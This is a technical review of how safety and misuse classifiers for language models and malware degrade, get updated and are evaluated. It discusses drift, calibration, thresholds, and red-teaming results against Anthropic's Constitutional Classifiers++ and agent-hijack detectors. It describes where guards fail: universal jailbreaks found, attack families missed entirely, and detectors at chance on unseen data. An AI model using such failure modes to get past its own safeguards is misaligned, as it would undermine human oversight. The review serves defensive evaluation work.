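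A classifier can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10%, this model could accept only about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts on 13 datasets held out of training. The rest would need some other decision, though ordinary traffic may contain a larger share of easy cases.

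When a classifier abstains, the service still has to decide what to do with the request. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists deferring to a human expert, deferring to a more powerful model, and collecting more data as options. A service can also answer with a less capable model, as Anthropic does with flagged biology requests.

In the example, suppose the service escalates the 9,090 flagged requests to a stronger language model that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The stronger model would stop 72 harmful requests and refuse 180 harmless ones, which is much better than blocking everything. However, it may do worse on the inputs that were unfamiliar to the first model. Human reviewers who spent two minutes on each request would need about 300 hours a day. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that developers should test the reliability and cost of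 the whole system, including its human reviewers, rather than assume that a case is safe once the model has passed it on.

Sending flagged inputs for labelling does not stop the current request, but it can improve later decisions. *AdaptiveGuard* continues training its guard on the prompts that its Mahalanobis detector flags. In the example, a random sample of 200 flagged requests would contain about two harmful ones, so labelling the sample would reduce false alarms much more than it would help the guard recognise the new misuse.

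## How fast do misuse classifiers go out of date, and how are they updated?

Some classifiers lose much of their accuracy within months, while others keep working well for at least a few months. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites research by Chen and colleagues in which an Android malware classifier trained on one year of data fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. A classifier for Windows and other files, described below, caught 94% of malware over the 12 weeks after its training data ended.

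Researchers call this kind of change in the data over time concept drift. The best record of it comes from malware, because researchers can date the files and public collections span many years. There is much less evidence for language models. One example is Sangfor's guard model, described earlier, which let through several new kinds of threat within about three months.

### Learning from the future

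Splitting a year of malware files at random into training and test data can give a classifier examples that it would not have had in real use. Malware comes in families, which are groups of closely related programs. If a family first appears in November, a random split puts some of its files in the training data, which makes their relatives in the test data easy to recognise. A real classifier trained in October would have no examples of that family.

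*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It tested two published detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how functions call one another. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

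| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. In the third row, a classifier can take a shortcut. If all the malware is older than the benign apps, it can treat a recent Android function as a sign that an app is benign.

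An unrealistic share of malware in the test data can distort results just as badly. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware range from 6% to 19%, but MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. Flagging every app in that test would do about as well, with a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. With 10% malware, flagging every app would give an F1 of only 0.18.

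Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose three constraints on tests:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the benign examples must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match the share that the classifier would meet in use.

They also propose a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises performance over N test periods. If f_k is the F1 (or another measure) in period k, then

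AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose one classifier has monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, and another has 0.65, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. Their AUTs are 0.60 and 0.61, so the second is slightly better if the developer leaves it alone for four months. A developer who retrains every month should choose the first. An AUT is therefore only useful if N matches how long the classifier will run between updates.

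### Windows malware in 2023 and 2024

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger time-ordered benchmark, with 3.2 million files in six formats, mostly for Windows. Each of its 64 weeks contributes the same number of files, half of them malicious. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing. The researchers removed near-copies within each week.

Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, without tuning it. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 94.5% of the malware in the 12-week test period. They conclude that their features resist drift over short periods. This does not conflict with the steep decline on Android, where the test data covered two years, because a 12-week test can't show what would happen after a year.

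Most of the malware in those 12 weeks also came from familiar families, so Joyce and colleagues ran two harder tests. Each combined a smaller set of malware with the same 303,000 benign files. PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of all files | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All malware from the 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
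| 75 families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every antivirus product missed at first | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

PR AUC, like precision, depends on how common malware is in the test set, so it would have fallen on the new families even if they were no harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues take its drop from 0.997 to 0.899 as a sign that performance degrades on new families. At the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate, the classifier wrongly flags 3,030 benign files. In the full test it also catches about 286,000 malicious files, so its precision is 99%. If it caught the same share of the 2,709 files from new families, it would flag about 2,560 of them and the same 3,030 benign files, so its precision would be 46%. Recall on the new families at a fixed false positive rate would show whether they are harder to detect, but the paper gives only the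 PR AUC.

The result for the initially undetected files is more convincing. The PR AUC was much lower than in the test of new families, even though malware was more than twice as common, which should have raised it. These files came from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so age is not the main explanation. They are hard because they evade detection, and a classifier can encounter such files on the day it is released.

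Training on more file formats did not generally improve performance on evasive files. For five of the six formats, a classifier trained on that format alone had a higher PR AUC on the evasive files than one trained on all six. Android apps were the exception. The Android-only classifier scored 0.24 and the one trained on all formats scored 0.76, though this comparison used only 256 evasive apps.

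### The update loop

Updating a classifier involves five steps, which the developer repeats for as long as the classifier is in use:

1. Notice that the inputs or the error rate have changed.
2. Select cases to label.
3. Label them.
4. Retrain the classifier on a mixture of new and old examples.
5. Test it again on old cases before releasing it.

A rising error rate is the most direct sign of drift, but measuring it requires labels, which can take a long time to arrive. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a file take about a year to stabilise. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before labelling a file benign. Waiting makes labels more accurate, but it also means the classifier is trained on older malware.

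The alternative is to look for changes that can be detected without labelling the new files. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained small decision trees on successive two-month periods of EMBER2024 and measured how much the trees' rules changed. They then checked, for the six largest families, whether these changes predicted a change in accuracy in the next period.

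When the trees had to tell one family from another, the best signal had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. When they had to tell a family from benign files, which is closer to the real task, the signals were unreliable. One signal had a correlation of 0.8 for the family wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same reading would have suggested improving accuracy on one family and declining accuracy on the other. Using two-week periods made the correlations even weaker. The trees still needed monitoring, because even with retraining every two months, accuracy on wacatac fell to 60% in the middle of the year, while it stayed around 98% for four of the other families.

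Retraining may also require new features. Kalný and colleagues describe work by Ceschin and colleagues, who updated the features along with the classifier whenever drift reached a certain level. This improved F1 by 22% on one Android dataset and 9% on another, compared with retraining the classifier alone. A new attack may depend on a system function that the old feature list leaves out, and retraining on the old list would not reveal it.

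### Why a missed attack produces no label

Developers usually can't label every input, so they choose the ones that seem most informative. A common form of active learning is to label inputs that score close to the classifier's threshold. This works well for borderline cases, but if a new kind of attack scores 0.02, far below the threshold, nobody reviews it. The missed attack doesn't change the classifier's measured precision either, because precision is calculated only from flagged inputs.

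If the developer then treats every unflagged input as benign, the missed attacks enter the training data with benign labels, and the retrained classifier learns to let them through with more confidence. The same can happen with malware. EMBER2024 labels a file benign if no antivirus product detects it after the waiting period, so malware that every product continues to miss would count as benign in both training and testing.

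Developers can look for misuse that a classifier missed by labelling a random sample of unflagged requests, but this takes many labels when misuse is rare. If one unflagged request in 10,000 belongs to a new attack, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. The developer would have to label about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling from requests that an OOD detector flags could reduce this number for attacks that look unusual.

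Other labels come from sources that don't depend on the classifier's score, such as reports from victims, investigations of banned accounts, and people the developer pays to attack the system. Malware researchers have an unusual advantage because VirusTotal, the service behind EMBER2024's labels, scans each file with about 70 antivirus products, so one product can detect what another misses. AI companies generally can't share private conversations with competitors to get the same kind of check.

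### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest policy is to retrain at fixed intervals. This needs no drift detector, but the developer retrains even when nothing has changed and may wait too long after a sudden change. Retraining only when a detector finds drift avoids both problems if the detector works.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared these policies on Android malware from five families. They put each family's files in date order and divided them into batches of 50. Their preferred drift detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of one batch. The system then calculates the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside it, for that batch and the next, and retrains if the difference between the two ratios exceeds a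 chosen limit. For example, if 5 of the first 50 files and 15 of the next 50 are outside, the ratios are 5/45 (0.11) and 15/35 (0.43), and the difference is 0.32.

The table gives the average accuracy of a small neural network under each policy.

| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | all |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Retrain after a one-class alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |
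| Retrain after a clustering alarm | 94.8% | about 58% |
| Retrain after a statistical test | 93.8% | about 69% |

Any retraining was much better than none. Retraining when the one-class alarm fired came within two points of retraining on every batch, but made about one and a half times as many errors (5.1% against 3.3%). An earlier study using the clustering alarm, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025), also found that drift-triggered retraining was generally within 1% of scheduled retraining.

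These results probably overstate the benefit of retraining. The classifiers had to distinguish malware families from each other, not malware from benign files. Under the every-batch policy, each classifier trained on the first 30 files in a batch and was tested on the other 20, as if correct labels were available immediately. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test files, which they acknowledge makes the accuracies an upper bound. The alarms ran on batches that someone had already sorted by family, whereas a deployed system would receive all the families mixed with benign files.

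A fairer test would measure how soon an alarm detects a real drop in performance. For EMBER2024, Alharbi and Syed propose counting the weeks between the start of a significant drop and the alarm. They would compare this delay with that of a trigger based on measured performance, with both set to give the same number of false alarms. The performance-based trigger has to wait for labels, so a signal that doesn't need labels could be useful even if it is less accurate.

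*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, reports that classifiers' performance may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

There is little evidence on whether trees or neural networks age better. When Berruz Chungata and colleagues retrained their classifiers on every batch, the boosted-tree library XGBoost had the lowest average accuracy, at 93.3%, compared with 96.7% for the neural network. But each classifier trained on only 60 files, 30 from each family, and boosted trees may need more. Without retraining, a support vector machine did best, at 84.2%. EMBER2024's published results cover only boosted trees, so they don't allow a comparison. Cai and Ye's tests on other time-ordered tables, described earlier, found no consistent advantage for either design.

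### Generating examples from written rules

Developers of language-model safeguards can create training data before an attack appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. The developers first write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about which content is allowed or forbidden. It might allow recipes for mustard but forbid instructions for mustard gas. A language model then uses the rules to generate many prompts and responses, both allowed and forbidden. Further steps translate these examples, change their style and rewrite them in the forms of known attacks. The developers then train one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs.

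This method can supply combinations of topic, language and disguise that are missing from collected data. It also makes policy changes easier, because the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no one found a technique that by itself got an early version of the system to answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In an automated test of a later version, the classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts in that test were synthetic, like much of the training data, so the 4.4% may not apply to attacks invented later. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a single technique that worked on every level.

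The generated examples can only be as varied as the rules and the model that expands them. If nobody thinks of a kind of disguise, the data will probably contain few examples of it. In the MOOD experiments, most of the benefit of varied data came from examples similar to the new failure, which suggests that such gaps matter. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, changes how the system reads an exchange but still has to be trained on examples of misuse.

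### Learning from a few observed attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that some attacks will succeed and aim to block a whole class of attacks soon after observing one or a few examples. All five methods they compared use what they call proliferation, in which a language model writes many variations on each observed attack, for example by applying the same disguise to other harmful requests. The best method then fine-tunes an input classifier on these variations and harmless prompts.

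Given one example of each attack strategy, this method reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For unfamiliar variants of those strategies, the factor was more than 15, which would cut a 30% success rate to less than 2%.

Using better models to generate the variations, and generating more of them, improved the result, so this approach may benefit from progress in language models. Someone still has to notice the first example, and that step fails when a new attack gets a low score. The OOD detector in *AdaptiveGuard*, described earlier, could find that example automatically, but only if the attack looks unusual.

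### When an update damages the classifier

Fine-tuning changes weights that the classifier also uses for familiar misuse. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions and answers from Alpaca. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to decide whether it had refused. They also measured the distance between each guard's average activations for harmful and for benign prompts.

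| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 12.3 | 10.0 |

The harmful and benign averages moved closer together in all three guards, and in Granite Guardian they became identical. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian was the most fragile because it stores the distinction in only a few directions in its activations. Identical averages could also mean that this training run failed in some more basic way, and repeating it with other random seeds would help check this.

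The refusal rates are hard to interpret. Guard models normally return labels, not refusals, and the keyword test classed 90% of Llama Guard's answers as ambiguous before any fine-tuning. Llama Guard's refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%, but with 20 prompts that is a change from one refusal to three. The evidence for WildGuard's decline is stronger, because the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% in a separate test on four public benchmarks.

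The training data also differed from what developers normally use to update a guard. Alpaca is used to train models to follow instructions, and it contains no correctly labelled harmful prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risk of adapting a guard to a company's general documents or conversations than of the risk of retraining it on a balanced set of labelled attacks and benign requests.

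Including old examples in each round of training is one way to limit the damage. Alharbi and Syed describe a malware method called MADAR that replays a mixture of typical and unusual examples from earlier data. Hossain and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × penalty

The penalty grows when the activations for a small set of harmful and benign prompts move along the directions that originally separated the two groups. It weights some directions more heavily than others, and λ increases when learning the new data conflicts with preserving the old distinction. With this penalty, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75%, and the success rate of attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning. But in one category, physical harm, the success rate of attacks on WildGuard rose from zero to 10%. Hossain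 and colleagues attribute this to too few prompts about physical harm in the set used to compute the penalty.

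## What should a test of a safety classifier measure?

A test should measure how much misuse the classifier catches when its false positive rate on real traffic is low enough for the product, and how much effort a determined attacker needs to get past it. Many published scores measure neither. They come from test sets with a large share of misuse, while in most products nearly every exchange is benign.

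### When misuse is rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, and its classifier catches 90 of them. The share of flags that are correct then depends almost entirely on how many of the other 999,900 exchanges it flags.

| False positive rate | Benign exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
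| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |

If π is the share of exchanges that are misuse, then

precision = π·recall / (π·recall + (1 − π)·false positive rate)

In the first row, increasing recall from 90% to 100% would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision.

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The classifier in the first row makes 10,009 errors and is 99.0% accurate, while a classifier that never flags anything makes only 100 errors and is 99.99% accurate.

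AUC can also hide poor recall at low false positive rates, because it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. If a product can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1%, only a hundredth of that range matters. A classifier that catches nothing at rates up to 1% and everything at higher rates would be useless for that product, yet its AUC is 0.99.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of an attack in the record of an AI agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then trained their own detectors. One, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions.

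The choice of benign examples affected precision as much as the attack rate did. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions and 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A precision figure therefore means little without the attack rate and the kind of benign examples used. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since developers rarely know the real one. It also points out that checking only high-value decisions, such as large bank transfers, can raise precision by raising the share of attacks among the cases checked.

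### Recall at matched false positive rates

For a fair comparison, classifiers' recall should be measured at the same false positive rate. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* instead compares guard models, including NVIDIA's, at their default thresholds. The benchmark was made in partnership with NVIDIA. It reports both recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, so readers can see the trade-off. But if one model catches more misuse and also blocks more safe prompts, they can't tell whether it is a better classifier or just has a stricter threshold.

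*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares a probe with two separate classifiers at the same refusal rate. Anthropic's researchers set each to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks succeeded.

The benign examples should resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of published attacks. The table shows the results for a linear probe on Llama-3-8B. Dolly contains curated instructions, and ToxicChat contains prompts that real users sent to a chatbot.

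| Benign data used to set the threshold | Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on ToxicChat | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 0.4% | 41.6% |

With the Dolly threshold, the probe had 88% recall but flagged one in eight prompts from real users. The researchers set that threshold with only 200 prompts, but chance would rarely push the actual rate above about 9%. At the 1% setting, the highest average recall of any detector on any of the four models was 41.6%, even though average AUCs reached 0.962.

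The averages also hide complete failures. With either ToxicChat threshold, the probe caught none of the attacks in one of the twelve families. Another detector, on Llama-2, had an AUC of 0.942 for that family but caught only 11% of its attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the first threshold. A test should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of attack, at several thresholds near the one in use.

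Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to repair the second detector by adding examples of the missed family to its reference data. On Llama-3, this raised recall on that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average recall on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, it lowered recall on the targeted family and cut the average for the others from 47% to under 10%. Retesting on old attacks, the last step of the update loop, would reveal such losses.

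Measuring a low false positive rate takes a lot of benign data. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 4 / (r²·p)

benign examples. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, calculates that measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter takes 64,000 examples. For a rate of 0.05% it would take 128,000. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the false positive rates in the table on 500 prompts, so the 0.4% represents two false alarms.

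### Can the scores be read as probabilities?

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 90% of the exchanges it scores at 0.9 are misuse. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

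Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a guard model makes 800 predictions with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 90% of them right, and makes 200 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. For the six that classify prompts, average ECE ranged from 14 points for WildGuard to 28 for the first Llama Guard. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but an ECE of 35 points, so a guard can classify unfamiliar-looking attacks well while its confidence is badly wrong.

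Newer guard models can also classify well but be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75 points, the lowest in the paper's comparison. Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers on the held-out benchmarks, but it had a much higher ECE and made more errors with over 90% confidence. Models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct can be poorly calibrated too. *CorrectGuard* reports that even the best of these models had an ECE of about 21 points on datasets left out of training, although the models still ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones fairly well.

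Some guards that reason before answering leave developers with almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were 0 or 1. If more than 1% of benign prompts score 1, any threshold that brings the false positive rate down to 1% also misses the attacks that score 1. At a 1% false positive rate, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

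Good calibration on a benchmark doesn't carry over to traffic where misuse is rare. If half of a benchmark is misuse, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the exchange is harmful. In the service with 100 harmful exchanges per million, the odds before looking at the exchange are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1. If harmful and benign exchanges otherwise look the same as in the benchmark, a score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

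Calibration alone is also not enough. A classifier that scores every exchange in that service at 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but detects nothing.

### Thresholds go out of date

A threshold set on old data can fail even when users send the same prompts. Activation probes are vulnerable to this because a language model's activations change when the developer updates it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the language model with a newer version.

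In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. An update that shifts all the scores by a similar amount hardly changes AUC, but it can push many benign prompts over a fixed threshold. Scores can also shift down, which lowers recall. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, one probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

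Shire and Kim ran 18 such tests in two groups of nine. In the first group, mostly updates from a raw base model to its instruction-following version, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second, mostly updates between later versions, it at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The groups also used different prompt formats, so the comparison doesn't show that updates between later versions are safer.

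Developers can restore the false positive rate to its target without new labels by scoring stored benign prompts with the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the first nine tests, this brought the rate to within 2% of its target on average. The reset did not fix recall, which ranged from 35% to 72% afterwards. Berlin also proposes converting the scores of each new release to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.5 always gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. Teams that use the scores could then keep their settings after an update.

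Berlin argues that false positive rates are easier to keep steady than precision because benign traffic changes more slowly than attacks. This is often reasonable, but a product launch in a new country can change benign traffic suddenly. His test used random splits of one set of credit-card transactions, so it shows that the conversion works when the benign data stay the same.

In the tests by Shire and Kim, the probes still ranked prompts well after an update, so resetting the threshold restored the false positive rate. A larger change could damage the ranking as well. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated drift in the embeddings that safety classifiers use and found that the classifiers failed abruptly at about 1% to 2% drift, after which their confidence was meaningless. The drift was artificial, so it is unclear how often real updates cause such failures.

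### How Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers++

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a probe with a separate classifier in a cascade to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested it on real traffic and paid people to attack it.

The traffic test was a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without acting on the results. In December 2025 the final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's own version of the previous-generation system, built for this study, refused 0.073% of production traffic. Measured against that version, the reduction is much smaller than the more than sevenfold drop from the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its earlier system. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%. These rates come from different periods, so small differences between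 them mean little.

A flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms. When misuse is very rare, the flag rate is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate, so a flag rate of 0.05% is good evidence that the system seldom blocks ordinary users. It doesn't measure how much misuse the system misses.

Anthropic relied on red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Participants looked for a method that would make the model answer eight target questions in detail. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table gives the counts for four systems, with 95% intervals. The intervals assume that vulnerabilities occur independently and at a constant rate per query (a Poisson model).

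| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Classifier that judges prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Anthropic presents the drop from 13 vulnerabilities to 2 as evidence that judging the prompt and response together is substantially more robust. The vulnerability rate halved, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure is about 15% for the final system compared with the previous generation. The results are all in the direction Anthropic expected, but the counts are too small to show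 how much the system improved, or whether it improved at all.

The intervals understate the uncertainty. Queries aren't independent, since one person may send thousands of variations on an idea. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through, and the systems protected different versions of Claude. Anthropic counted queries only from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. This excludes people who used the free access for other purposes, but it also makes the query count depend on the classifier being tested.

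Time is another measure of an attacker's effort. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the paid programme had also failed to find one for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result therefore depends partly on who is searching and what tools they use.

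Grading the answers has an advantage over counting the attack prompts that get through, because a prompt can evade a classifier and still produce nothing useful. But the grades can be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only 3 gave actionable help by a stricter standard. Anthropic used language models to grade answers against a list of expected details for each question.

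Anthropic discloses the traffic dates, flag rates, query counts, red-teaming hours and definition of a vulnerability, which is enough for outsiders to calculate the intervals above. It doesn't disclose the share of flagged queries that were actually harmful, which they would need to calculate precision. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5's new classifier sent 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more misuse.

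### The rule of three

A test with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If a classifier misses a share p of attacks, the probability that it catches all n attacks in an independent random sample is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, a classifier that misses none of 300 attacks could still have a true miss rate as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rule also applies to false alarms. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 benign sessions, and they report that its false positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could then be as low as 77%.

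As with the earlier guarantees, n is the number of independent draws, so if the 300 attacks come from only 30 templates, the limit could be about 10%.

The rule fails against an adaptive attacker, who searches for an attack that works and then reuses it. Even someone who picked attacks at random from the test distribution would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past a classifier with a 1% miss rate in 300 independent attempts. Adaptive testing has broken defences that had passed fixed tests.

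### A test plan

A developer should test on real traffic first, because the results determine the threshold for every other test. Choosing a new threshold for each test set would hide the failures that matter in deployment.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | How often the classifier flags exchanges at the chosen threshold, and how many cases reviewers will receive | Recall, because nobody has labelled the misuse it missed |
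| Hard negatives | Whether it flags harmless requests that use alarming words or topics | The false positive rate on ordinary traffic |
| Unseen sources | Whether it relies on quirks of the datasets in its training data | Performance on a source built in a very different way |
| Unseen categories | Recall on kinds of misuse that the developer deliberately left out of training | Recall on kinds that nobody has thought of |
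| Later dates | How quickly performance fell over a particular period | When the next sudden change will come |
| Adaptive testing | That a successful attack exists, and roughly how much effort it took to find | That no successful attack exists |

Testing a classifier on data from an unseen source can reverse the conclusion of a test on data from its training source. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One of these methods reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo sessions, largely because a few fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly all the attacks. AlignmentCheck, a language model prompted to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request, was not trained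 on either benchmark and had an AUC of 0.93. But with its usual decision rule, only about 10% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

Developers can also gradually make a test less like the training data. Abbasi and colleagues did this by hiding the names of some or all of the tools that the agents used. A neural network that used the sequence of tools had an AUC of 0.936 when every name was visible and 0.674 when every name was hidden. A logistic regression that ignored tool names had an AUC of 0.830. The developer of an agent that keeps gaining new tools should therefore report how many of the tools in a test were also in the training data.

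Hard negatives measure how often a classifier flags harmless inputs that resemble misuse, while real traffic measures how often it flags harmless inputs in actual use. Averaging the two false-alarm rates is unhelpful because the importance of the first depends on how common such inputs are. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of difficult security questions may be acceptable if those questions are rare, but it could be useless in a product for security researchers.

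For adaptive testing, the developer should report how many participants there were, how many hours they spent, what access and tools they had, and what counted as a success. The test should cover the whole deployed system as well as the classifier, because even a classifier with perfect scores gives no protection against an exchange that never reaches it. Anthropic found during development that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks.
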